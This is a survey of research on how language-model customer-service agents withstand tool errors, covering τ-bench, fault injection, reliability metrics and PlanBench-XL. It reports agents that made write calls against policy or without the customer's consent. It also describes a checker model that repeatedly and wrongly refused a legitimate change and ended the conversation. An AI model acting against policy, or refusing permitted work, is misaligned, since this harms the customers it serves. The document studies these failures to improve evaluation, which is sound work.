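# How well language-model agents withstand errors in multi-step retail and customer-service tool chains

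## How a customer-service agent works through a chain of tool calls

A customer-service agent is a language model that a company has connected to its own software. For example, when a customer writes that a desk lamp is too bright, the model looks up the order, finds a dimmer lamp and books the exchange without an employee's help. The model can access the company's records only by writing a request to a function that the company provides, such as one that fetches an order by its number. The software runs the function and returns the result as text. Each request is a tool call. Most customers' problems take several calls, and later calls usually need something that an earlier one returned, so the series is called a tool chain.

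Any call in the chain can go wrong. A server can time out, a database can hold last month's price, or the model can pick the wrong lamp from a list. Researchers measure how well agents handle errors mainly through fault injection. They deliberately make tools fail or return false results, then count the tasks the agent still completes.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, write the loop as three equations, which in words come to this:

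- action = A(request, history, tools)
- result = E(action)
- new history = old history + (action, result)

The agent, A, reads the customer's request, everything that has happened so far and the list of available tools, then chooses whether to call a tool, reason further, or stop. The environment, E, is here the company's software. In customer service, a message to the customer is also an action, and the customer's answer is its result. The loop runs until the agent stops or reaches its step limit.

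The last equation shows how an error can affect later steps. The agent adds the tool's output to the history whether or not it is correct, and bases every later choice on that history.

### Exchanging a lamp

Exchanging a delivered item illustrates the loop. The tools and records in this example come from the simulated shop in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which was built to test agents. A customer, Mei Kovacs, paid $137.94 for a white, medium-brightness desk lamp with a USB plug. She wants a dimmer one, preferably with an AC adapter.

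| Step | Kind | What it needs | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the customer | read call | email, or name and zip code, from the customer | user ID |
| 2. Read the profile | read call | user ID (step 1) | order numbers, payment methods |
| 3. Read the order | read call | order number (step 2) | status, item IDs, product IDs, prices paid |
| 4. Read the product's variants | read call | product ID (step 3) | item ID, options, price and stock of each variant |
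| 5. Check the store's policy | no call | order status (step 3), policy text | permission or refusal |
| 6. Ask for confirmation | message | old item (step 3), new item and price (step 4) | yes or no |
| 7. Make the exchange | write call | order number and payment method (step 2), old item ID (step 3), new item ID (step 4), the customer's yes (step 6) | updated order |

The first four calls in this chain are read calls, which only fetch information, and the last is a write call, which changes a record. Under the test in *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a call depends on an earlier one when the value of one of its arguments comes from the earlier call's result. Values that the customer supplies do not count. Step 3 would not depend on step 2 if Kovacs had known her order number, but she did not, so the five calls form a single line. The write call takes values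 directly from three of the four earlier results.

The policy in step 5 is text that the agent receives with its instructions. An order can be exchanged only if its status is "delivered" and the replacement is a variant of the same product. The agent must list the details and obtain an explicit yes, and it may make only one exchange call per order. The software enforces part of this policy. The exchange tool checks the order's status, whether the new item is in stock and whether the payment method exists. It doesn't check whether the customer said yes or whether the new lamp suits her.

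### Three errors and where they lead

Suppose the call in step 4 times out and the agent receives an error message instead of the list of lamps. This is an explicit failure, meaning a tool error that produces an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) calls this a "loud" failure. A read call changes nothing, so the agent can repeat it, and if the server has recovered, the exchange continues a few seconds late.

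The same timeout is harder to handle in step 7, which is a write call. *UndoBench* (2026) distinguishes the reply that the agent sees from the call's side effect on the records. After a timeout, the agent has no reply and can't tell whether the side effect happened. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) describes the agent's options. Retrying may carry out the action twice, assuming success may hide an action that never happened, and stopping leaves the outcome uncertain. In this shop, the agent can find out by reading the order again, because a completed exchange changes its status to "exchange requested". If the agent instead retries blindly after a completed exchange, it gets the message that a "non-delivered order cannot be exchanged", and if it takes this literally, it will wrongly tell Kovacs that the exchange failed. The tool's status check at least prevents a second exchange, whereas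 a refund tool without such a check could pay twice.

Now suppose that step 4 works but lists the dim lamp with the AC adapter at $134.02 instead of its true price, $143.02. This is a silent error, which Zhang and colleagues define as a tool result that differs from the correct one in a way that matters to the task, yet is plausible, has the right format and carries no sign of failure. The agent subtracts and promises Kovacs a refund of $3.92, and she accepts. The exchange tool calculates the price difference from the shop's own product records and charges her $5.08. The order now contains the right lamp, but not on the terms she agreed to. The tool's reply includes the true difference, so an attentive agent can notice the contradiction, but by then it has used the one exchange that the policy allows. A false price can also lead the agent to order the wrong item. If Kovacs had asked for the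 cheapest lamp in stock, the agent would have chosen this one over the $135.24 lamp, which is actually the cheapest.

In the last case, every tool works but the agent supplies a wrong argument. Yao and colleagues print a conversation in which an agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, did this. The shop listed twelve variants of the lamp, eight of them in stock. The agent offered two with an AC adapter, one of low brightness and one of medium, although Kovacs already had medium brightness. The customer, simulated by a language model for the test, chose the medium lamp, and the agent put that item's ID into the write call. The item existed, was in stock and belonged to the right product, so the tool accepted it and reported success, leaving the wrong lamp in the order.

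No tool returned a false result here, so the case does not meet the definition of a silent error. *Tools Fail* (2024) likewise distinguishes between a model entering the wrong numbers into a calculator and the calculator itself being broken. Wrong input can be just as hard to notice, because although a nonexistent item ID produces an error message, an existing but unsuitable one produces a confirmation.

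### Which faults an agent can recover from

A fault is recoverable if the agent still has a way to complete the task. In the GPT-4o conversation, for example, the customer first gave an email address that was not on file, and the look-up tool returned "user not found". The agent then asked for her name and zip code, used the other look-up tool and got the user ID.

Researchers define recoverable faults differently. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) counts a fault as recoverable if a retry can succeed, which includes a passing timeout but not a suspended account. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) use a wider definition that requires only that at least one valid path to the answer exists, by retrying, switching to another tool or checking one source against another. The failed email look-up is unrecoverable by the narrow definition, since the same address will fail every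 time, but recoverable by the wider one. The wider definition fits customer service better, because a customer cares whether the exchange happens, not which look-up tool found her.

A careful agent can find the false price of $134.02 before the write call if a second read would return the correct $143.02 or if another tool holds it. If every source repeats the false price, no agent can find the error, so a failure is not a fair measure of the agent's skill. Tests may still include cases the agent cannot solve for another purpose. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), the right behaviour when every useful path is blocked is to pass the case to a human.

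### How errors add up along the chain

The simplest model of a long chain needs three numbers. A task takes n steps, each step goes wrong with probability e, and the agent repairs a share r of the errors before they do harm. A step then ends badly with probability e(1 − r) and well with probability 1 − e(1 − r). If the steps are independent, the probabilities multiply:

success = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

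With an error in one step out of ten (e = 0.10), the formula gives these chances of completing the task:

| Steps | No repair (r = 0) | Half repaired (r = 0.5) | Nine in ten repaired (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 81% | 96% |
| 8 | 43% | 66% | 92% |
| 16 | 19% | 44% | 85% |

An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time and repairs none of its errors completes about 43% of eight-step tasks. If it repairs half of its errors, it completes about 44% of sixteen-step tasks.

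*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) separates the rate at which a checking procedure catches errors from the rate at which it fixes the ones it has caught. The repair share r is the product of the two. An agent that notices 60% of its errors and fixes three quarters of those has r = 0.45, which gives a 64% success rate over eight steps. Dastidar's version of the formula also has a term for false alarms, in which the agent "corrects" a step that was right and makes it wrong. The simple formula leaves this out, and the omission can be serious because right steps far outnumber wrong ones. With e = 0.10, making 5% of the right steps wrong cancels the benefit of r = 0.45.

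The formula also makes two less obvious assumptions, that all steps are equally risky and that every step must succeed. Copying a user ID from one call to the next, however, is easier than choosing among twelve lamps. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) makes the second assumption an explicit condition of its proof for the case without repair, where the final answer is correct if and only if all the steps are. A real agent, however, can sometimes make a useless call and still finish the task.

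The most doubtful assumption is that steps fail independently. *GraphFlow* (2026), which applies the same arithmetic to clinical workflows, points out that one outage can affect several calls at once, while retries and human help reduce the damage, so real success rates may be higher or lower than predicted. The agent's history also links the steps, because a false price read in step 4 is still in that history at step 6.

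*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the simple formula by multiplying (1 − λ) over all the steps, where λ is the chance that the task fails at a given step if it has not failed earlier. The simple formula is the case in which λ equals e(1 − r) at every step. If λ rises after an early mistake, long chains do worse than the failure rate on the opening steps would suggest.

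Wang and colleagues also work through a model in which an error can be repaired some steps after it enters. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed beyond rescue. The numbers are invented but plausible. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If errors are never repaired, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about six in ten survive. An error can therefore stay in the history for a while without ruining the run, provided that the agent keeps a fair chance of finding it.

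### How researchers score agents

The success rate is the share of attempts that complete the task correctly. An agent that correctly completes 60 of 100 exchanges has a success rate of 60%. Papers often call this figure pass@1.

A shop also needs to know whether the agent will handle the same request properly every time. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this purpose (spoken "pass hat k"): the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent attempts a task m times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

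pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, although the success rate is 75%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reserves the word "reliability" for this all-attempts-succeed measure. Two agents with the same success rate can differ enormously on it. One that always completes half of the tasks and never the other half has a success rate of 50% and a pass^8 of 50%. One that has an even chance on every task has the same success rate and a pass^8 of 0.4%.

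An agent is more efficient if it completes a task with fewer tool calls, conversation turns, tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) or dollars. An agent that completes the lamp exchange in five calls is more efficient than one that takes nine. Efficiency should be measured only on completed tasks, because otherwise an agent that gives up after one call would look the most efficient.

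Agents may do well in one domain and badly in another. A domain is a line of business, such as retail or airline service, with its own tools, records and rules. Researchers keep a held-out domain out of training, tuning and test design, and use it only to check whether a result recurs. For example, a team might adjust its agent on retail and airline tasks and then test it on telecom tasks.

To find out whether the best models in one domain are also the best in another, researchers compare the two orderings by rank correlation, a number from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Spearman's version, for m models without ties, is

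ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's ranks in the two domains, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in retail and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in telecom, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. The formula uses only the order of the models, so a lead of one percentage point counts for as much as a lead of thirty.

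## Simulated retail, airline and telecom service: the τ-bench family

The shop that sold Mei Kovacs her lamp is part of τ-bench, the test that most later work on customer-service agents builds on. The name stands for tool, agent and user. Yao and colleagues at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, released it in June 2024 with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

### How a task works

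A language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer. It follows written instructions that the agent can't see. The agent works with the company's policy and tools, as in the lamp exchange. The retail database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Under her instructions, if she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so the agent should return the bottle and change nothing else.

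When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. The agent passes only if both checks succeed, with no partial credit. It may word its messages freely and make any number of read calls. This grading is fast and needs no human judgment, but it works only if the instructions and the policy allow exactly one outcome. To find ambiguous tasks, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected those it rarely or never completed.

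The grading does not depend on how the agent reached the final state. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that returns the bottle without asking for the customer's consent breaks the policy and still passes. The tools also work as designed, so an agent sees an error message only if it makes an invalid request. τ-bench on its own therefore measures how often agents make mistakes, not how well they handle broken tools.

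GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of 2024, completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks, where the policy is more complicated. Its pass^8 on retail was about 25%. With the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so GPT-4o must have completed some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

### From two domains to four

In the original domains, the customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools. For example, the agent can't restart a customer's phone, so it has to ask the customer to do it and report what happened. Some steps of the tool chain therefore depend on the customer, who can misunderstand a request or misreport the result.

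A program assembles the telecom tasks from small components, which lets researchers control the tasks' difficulty and check solutions automatically. Barres and colleagues also tested agents without a user, to separate reasoning errors from communication errors. Success rates fell significantly when the agents had to guide a user.

On March 18, 2026, Sierra released τ³-bench, which added spoken conversations and a banking domain where the agent must search a collection of documents for information. The version in Harbor's *tau3-bench* (2026) has 375 tasks in retail, airline, telecom and banking.

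In the spoken tasks, according to Sierra, the main obstacle is identifying the customer, because every later step fails once the agent mishears a name or an email address. *τ-Voice* tested voice agents on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks. With background noise and varied accents, they retained only 30–45% of text agents' capability.

### Scores in 2026

Newer models do much better in text than GPT-4o did. On November 20, 2026, GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, had the highest score in OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench: Airline*, at 80.0%. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many model providers, uses the test to compare providers, not model capability. The year-old model's lead suggests that these airline tasks no longer separate the strongest models well.

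Scores differ widely between domains. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* reproduces the results that the German company Aleph Alpha published for its model Kolibri-1 in October 2026:

| Domain | Kolibri-1's success rate |
|---|---|
| Telecom | 94.7% |
| Airline | 76.7% |
| Retail | 69.9% |
| Banking (τ³-bench) | 38.1% |

The same model thus solves nearly all the telecom tasks but fails most of the banking ones. Barres (2026) reports that the best success rate in banking rose from 25.5% in March 2026 to 37.4% in May. A τ-bench score therefore means little without the domain. It also means little without the task version, because Sierra corrected many tasks for τ³-bench.

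### Extra and missing write calls

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, asked whether some steps matter more than others for success. They counted the write calls in each run and compared the number with that in a successful run of the same task. If the successful run has one write call and the agent makes two or none, the run has a write deviation of 1. They did the same for all other steps, such as read calls. They then fitted a logistic regression, which relates the two deviations to the probability of success, p:

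ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × (write deviation) + b₂ × (other deviation)

The odds of success are p / (1 − p). An agent with an 80% chance of success has odds of 4, because it succeeds four times for every failure. Each additional write deviation multiplies the odds by e^b₁, the odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio of 0.04 means the odds fall by 96%.

| Model | Domain | Odds ratio, write calls | Odds ratio, other steps |
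|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 0.04 | 0.81 |

The effects are largest for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. One extra or missing write call cuts its odds of success by 96% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. The abstract of *SABER* swaps the two domains, but the results table and its discussion give 96% for airline. If a run starts with an 80% chance of success, one write deviation on an airline task reduces the odds from 4 to 0.16, or a 14% chance. One deviation in the other steps leaves a 76% chance.

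Much of this difference follows from how τ-bench grades. An extra refund leaves the wrong amount in the database, so the run fails, while an extra look-up doesn't change the database. The regression also ignores what the calls contain. When GPT-4o exchanged Kovacs's lamp for the wrong one, its write deviation was 0 because it made one exchange, as required. In other runs, a missing write call may result from a much earlier error. For example, an agent that misreads an order's status will refuse a valid exchange, which the regression counts as a write deviation. The analysis therefore shows where errors become final without identifying where they began.

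That still makes write calls a good place to check an agent's work, especially since they account for only 14–18% of steps. The safeguard that gave *SABER* its name uses a second model to describe each planned change to the customer in plain language and ask for confirmation. The safeguard also reminds the agent of the relevant rules and shortens the conversation history.

Qwen3-Thinking, a 2025 model from Alibaba, gained most from the safeguard. Its success rate on a corrected version of the airline tasks rose from 58.5% to 78.2%. GPT-5 rose only from 78.9% to 82.0% on the same tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 82.3% to 81.0% on the corrected retail tasks. Real customers may benefit less, since a simulated customer has written instructions to check the agent's plan against. Cuadron and colleagues note that simulated users simplify how people respond.

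### Faulty airline tasks

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks because many had wrong answer keys. In one airline task, the key required the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, which this customer did not want to do, so an agent that followed the policy failed. In one retail task, the key required the agent to exchange an item for itself, which the policy forbids.

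Other tasks were too vague. For example, a customer with two credit cards might ask to pay with "the credit card", but the grader accepts only one. Cuadron and colleagues found underspecified instructions in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. They estimate that faults in the data limited success rates to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks.

Correcting the tasks changed the order of the models. The following success rates are averages over three runs without the *SABER* safeguard:

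| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |

Correcting the airline tasks moved GPT-5 from last place to first, and the rank correlation between the original and corrected airline rankings is −0.5. The corrections also changed the rank correlation between the airline and retail rankings from −0.5 to 0.5. Three models are far too few to show whether rankings carry over from one domain to another, but this example shows that faulty tasks can make rankings seem to differ between domains.

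In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead removed the 24 airline tasks with known errors and kept the other 26. The Princeton University group published results for thirteen agents with and without the faulty tasks. Success rates ranged from 21.3% to 58.8% on *τ-bench (airline, original)* and from 32.1% to 83.1% on *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Some of the increase may have come from a change in difficulty, since the removed tasks were not a random sample.

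For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025), at its highest reasoning setting, completed 51.6% of the original tasks and 67.7% of the clean ones. If both figures come from the same runs, it passed about 34% of the faulty tasks. On the clean tasks, it dropped from fifth to sixth by success rate but rose from fifth to fourth by the group's overall reliability score.

Even a correct task is not a valid test if the agent has already seen the answer. The Princeton group removed some earlier results from *TAU-bench Airline* because one agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

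### Tool faults in the Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 clean airline tasks. To measure how well the agents handle tool failures, they ran the tasks with and without injected faults and divided one success rate by the other:

fault score = min(success rate with faults / success rate without faults, 1)

A program triggers a fault in 20% of tool calls. Nine in ten are explicit failures (timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network failures). The rest are truncated, malformed or empty results. None of the faults is a plausible but false value, such as a wrong price.

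Twelve of the thirteen agents in *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* handled these faults almost perfectly, with fault scores between 0.95 and 1.00. The exception was *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, a 2024 model, which scored 0.81. It completed 42.3% of the 26 tasks without faults, so its score corresponds to a loss of only about two tasks.

However, few faults reached the agents. In the published pseudocode, the program that triggers a fault also retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees the fault only if all three retries fail. The chance of this for any one call is

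0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2%. In a run with ten tool calls, the agent has about a 19% chance of seeing any fault at all. In the other runs, the retry program has already dealt with any failure, and the agent only has to wait slightly longer. *Bench2Robust* injects faults into the same kinds of tasks more heavily.

The fault score also doesn't measure how many tasks an agent can complete. *Claude 3 Haiku*, from March 2024, and *GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, both have a perfect score of 1.00, although they completed 20.5% and 79.5% of the tasks, respectively. Since the score can't exceed 1, it also doesn't show when an agent does better with faults than without them, which can easily happen by chance with 26 tasks.

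Changing the customer's wording sometimes lowered success rates more than injecting tool faults did. GPT-5.2's success rate did not change under tool faults, but it fell to 89% of its original level when customers wrote their requests with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

### How slowly reliability has improved

Rabanser and colleagues combine scores for robustness, consistency and predictability into an overall reliability score between 0 and 1. Robustness covers reworded requests and changed data formats as well as tool faults. They report safety separately so that averaging doesn't hide rare but serious harm. They conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while success rates rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, a test of general tasks such as web research and working with files.

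The group's results for the two models with perfect fault scores show where the gains on τ-bench came from:

| Clean airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.89 |

Robustness could hardly rise, because it was already near its maximum in 2024. Consistency also started high, but partly for a bad reason. Its most important component compares outcomes over five attempts at each task. If an agent succeeds in a share p of the attempts, its score for the task is

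(2p − 1)²

This score is 1 if the agent always succeeds, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 1 again if it always fails. A weak model can therefore get a high score by failing the same tasks every time. The pass^k measure avoids this problem because it gives credit only for repeated success.

About five sixths of the difference in overall reliability between the two models comes from predictability. After each task, the agent states how confident it is that it succeeded. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared difference between this confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that always states 100% confidence gets a score equal to its success rate, so its score rises when it completes more tasks, even though its confidence remains uninformative.

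The overall score is therefore a poor basis for comparing how fast reliability and success rates improve, because weak models score high on some parts of it and other parts rise automatically with success. The more direct evidence is that even capable agents often succeed in one attempt at a task and fail in the next. Rabanser and colleagues found this inconsistency across the models they tested, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

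### When a model judges the outcome

The database check requires a correct answer for every task, which a company serving real customers doesn't have. Many companies instead ask a language model to read the conversation and decide whether the agent succeeded. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared the two methods on 2,160 τ²-bench conversations from November 2026 research. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two OpenAI models from April 2025, and attempted 50 airline and 40 retail tasks.

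The judge, also GPT-4.1 mini, read the messages and tool calls but saw neither the correct answer nor the policy. It agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of the conversations because it was far too lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that failed the database check and failed only 17 of those that passed. Randomness does not explain the disagreement, since the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice.

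To find out which method was right, Im and a colleague labeled 120 conversations without seeing either verdict. Im then weighted the results to represent all 2,160. The database check agreed with the human labels on whether the agent had handled the request correctly 81.8% of the time, and the judge agreed 58.4% of the time. A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 73.7%. When Im also gave this model the policy, it became too strict and failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the human reviewers considered correct in every respect.

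The database check also made mistakes, wrongly passing 7.0% of the conversations and wrongly failing 11.2%. It was especially poor at detecting policy violations, as expected from τ-bench's design. Its verdicts matched the human labels on policy compliance 65.3% of the time, while assuming that every agent had complied would have matched 68.8%. The human reviewers often disagreed about the policy, so these labels are less certain than those for task success.

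In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent made a write call when it should have made none, for example by canceling a reservation against policy. The database check failed all 11, but the original judge passed them. A much simpler rule, which checks only whether the task requires a write call and whether the agent made one, also caught every case. The rule misses write calls with the wrong contents, such as the exchange of Kovacs's lamp for the wrong variant, but it needs no model and much less information than a full answer key contains.

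Im also tried to prevent forbidden write calls by having a second model check them in advance. Unlike the *SABER* safeguard, which relied on the customer's confirmation, this checker relied on a shortened record of the conversation. It did not significantly reduce these calls, and it rejected valid requests in some retail conversations. In one, the order's status began at character 950 of a tool result, but the checker received only the first 800 characters. It rejected the change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm the status, and the safeguard then ended the conversation without making the change the customer was entitled to.

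## Retail tasks that need at least five chained calls: PlanBench-XL

In τ-bench, the agent must also talk to a customer and apply a policy, so the length of the tool chain is only one source of difficulty. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removes the customer and the policy and makes the chain longer. In each of its 327 tasks, the agent must find one piece of information in a shop's records, which takes at least five calls.

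PlanBench-XL also makes the agent find its tools with a search function instead of giving it a list, because a large company may have more tools than fit into a model's instructions.

### How the tools and tasks are built

The test uses 56 types of retail data, such as order IDs and refund statuses. Each tool takes one to five types and returns another. For example, one takes a shipment ID and returns the ID of its order. GPT-5.2 proposed the tools, then removed the redundant and unrealistic ones. It also removed tools that an agent doesn't need, such as one that multiplies quantity by unit price. This left 185 working tools. Five of the researchers rated 50 tools for realism and gave them an average of 4.3 out of 5.

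The other 1,480 of the 1,665 tools don't help. Each working tool has five unreliable copies, with the problem noted in their descriptions, for example that the value comes from an outdated cache. Each working tool also has three stand-ins, which appear only when the researchers block that tool. Without blocking, the agent searches among 1,110 tools, and one in six works.

Since every tool has fixed input and output types, a program can list all valid paths from the known data to the answer. Liu and colleagues kept only tasks whose shortest path has at least five calls, and the hardest tasks need nine.

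The agent has 100 turns, and in each it can search for tools, call a tool or give its answer. It can search forward ("what can I get from an order ID?"), backward ("what returns an account number?") or for a tool that connects two given types of data. A search returns up to 30 tools, including every working tool that matches.

PlanBench-XL accepts an answer only if the value is right and the agent obtained the requested type of data from a working tool. This prevents agents from passing by guessing, but it also means a correct value can fail. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to find the payment method used for a purchase and correctly answered "pm_9001". The run failed because the agent had looked up the customer's default payment method, which happened to be the same one. This strict rule is defensible because customers don't always pay with their default card.

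The same rule applies to tool inputs, where it is less realistic. GPT-5.4 failed a run after it repeatedly passed "pm_9001" to a tool that needs a payment method ID. The tool rejected the value because the agent had obtained it as a default payment method. Real software usually checks the value, not its origin, so some failures on PlanBench-XL would not occur in a real shop.

All the tools behave like read calls. Even those that represent an action, such as creating a record, only return a value like a confirmation number. A useless call therefore uses up a turn but does no damage, unlike an extra refund in τ-bench.

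### From a delivery attempt to a payment account

In one task, the accounting team knows only the ID of a delivery attempt and wants to know which account paid for the purchase. One of the valid paths has eight calls:

| Call | Known | Obtained | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | delivery attempt (dla_15001) | shipment | shp_14001 |
| 2 | shipment | order | ord_7001 |
| 3 | order | return request | rrq_16001 |
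| 4 | return request | internal review of the return | raud_17001 |
| 5 | internal review | refund | ref_18001 |
| 6 | refund | payment authorization | auth_11001 |
| 7 | payment authorization | payment intent (the record that starts a payment) | pi_10001 |
| 8 | payment intent | account | acct_tok_4242 |

The task gets difficult after the second call. An agent that has the order will naturally look for a tool that leads from the order to its payment, but searches for a direct link to the payment method or the authorization code find nothing. The customer returned the purchase, which the request doesn't mention, and the refund record points to the original payment, so the agent has to find the payment through the returns department.

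Searching backward helps here. By searching for tools that return an account number, the agent can find that a payment intent would be enough, and then look for a way to get one. Another eight-call route goes from the authorization to the payment method and then to the account.

### Scores of ten models

Liu and colleagues tested ten models in June 2026, without blocked tools:

| Model | Success rate | Average turns | Searches per tool call | Invalid tool calls |
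|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 77.06% | 19.6 | 1.6 | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.08% | 31.4 | 2.8 | 8.3% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 52.19% | 57.9 | 10.4 | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.90% | 22.9 | 2.7 | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.96% | 19.1 | 2.2 | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 3.07% | 10.8 | 2.0 | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.75% | 12.0 | 1.6 | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.92% | 35.7 | 0.1 | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 25.7 | 0.2 | 6.1% |
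| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00% | 21.6 | 1.5 | 18.0% |

The success rates of the top four models have a margin of error of about five percentage points, so Gemini-3.1-Pro's lead is clear, but Gemini-3.5-Flash and GPT-5.4 are practically tied. Half of the models completed almost none of the tasks.

Although the two models tied, Gemini-3.5-Flash used two and a half times as many turns as GPT-5.4 and spent nearly all of them searching. Based on the averages, it made about 52 searches and five tool calls per task, compared with 16 and six for GPT-5.4.

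However, these averages include failed runs, so they don't show which model is more efficient. Gemini-3.5-Flash rarely stops early, and about 91% of its failed runs ended after repeated searches without an answer. If all of these runs used the full 100 turns, its other runs averaged only about 26. GPT-5.4 usually fails by stopping early, which lowers its average. On completed tasks, the two models may well be similarly efficient.

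Models that discovered more types of data through search also completed more tasks (correlation 0.90). Half of the models scored near zero, so this correlation mostly reflects the gap between strong and weak models. Search direction may be more informative. Llama-3.1-8B searched forward about 17 times for every backward search, and Qwen3-14B about 14 times. An agent that searches this way keeps finding calls it can make next, but not necessarily calls that lead to the answer.

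### Finding the tools and using them

To check that the search function worked, Liu and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B 185 tasks that need only one tool call. The model completed 86% of them. If each step of a longer chain succeeded independently at that rate, it would complete about 47% of five-call tasks and 30% of eight-call tasks, but it completed none of the 327 longer tasks. A one-call task states both what the agent has and what it needs, while a long task requires the agent to work out the intermediate records itself.

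*Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2026) separated these two abilities by testing three newer models on 75 PlanBench-XL tasks. In one condition, the agent had only the tools that a task requires, and in another it also had the stand-ins for those tools. In the remaining conditions, the agent used tools retrieved from a catalog of 1,897 that included all of PlanBench-XL's unreliable copies and stand-ins.

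| Tools the agent receives | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the required tools | 76.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Required tools and their stand-ins | 48.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| 500 tools, retrieved once at the start | 18.7% | 30.7% | 22.7% |
| Tools from repeated searches (MCP-Zero) | 18.7% | 37.3% | 32.0% |
| Tools from repeated searches (BRIA) | 22.7% | 37.3% | 38.7% |

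Two of the three models completed every task when they had the right tools, so they can handle chains of five to nine calls. But they completed less than 40% of the tasks even with the best search method.

The later steps of a task are hard to infer from the request. In one task, the agent knows a shipment ID and a customer's name and has to find out when a refund was completed. It must go from the shipment to the order, the return request, the internal review, the refund and then the completion time. Nothing in the request indicates a need to search for an internal review. When the agent was given 50 tools retrieved once at the start, they never covered a complete path in any task, and all three models scored zero.

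Mazhar and colleagues' method, BRIA, searches again whenever the agent lacks something, describing what the agent has and what it needs next. GPT-6 Luna saw a complete path in only 83 of all 327 tasks. It completed about 82% of those 83 tasks and at most 12% of the others.

These scores can't be compared directly with those from June. PlanBench-XL's own search function returns every working tool that matches the requested types, while Mazhar and colleagues ranked tools by the similarity of their descriptions. Their search can miss a working tool among its many near copies. How much finding tools adds to the difficulty therefore depends on how good the search function is. Mazhar and colleagues also required the agent to call every tool on at least one valid path.

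### Three kinds of blocked tool

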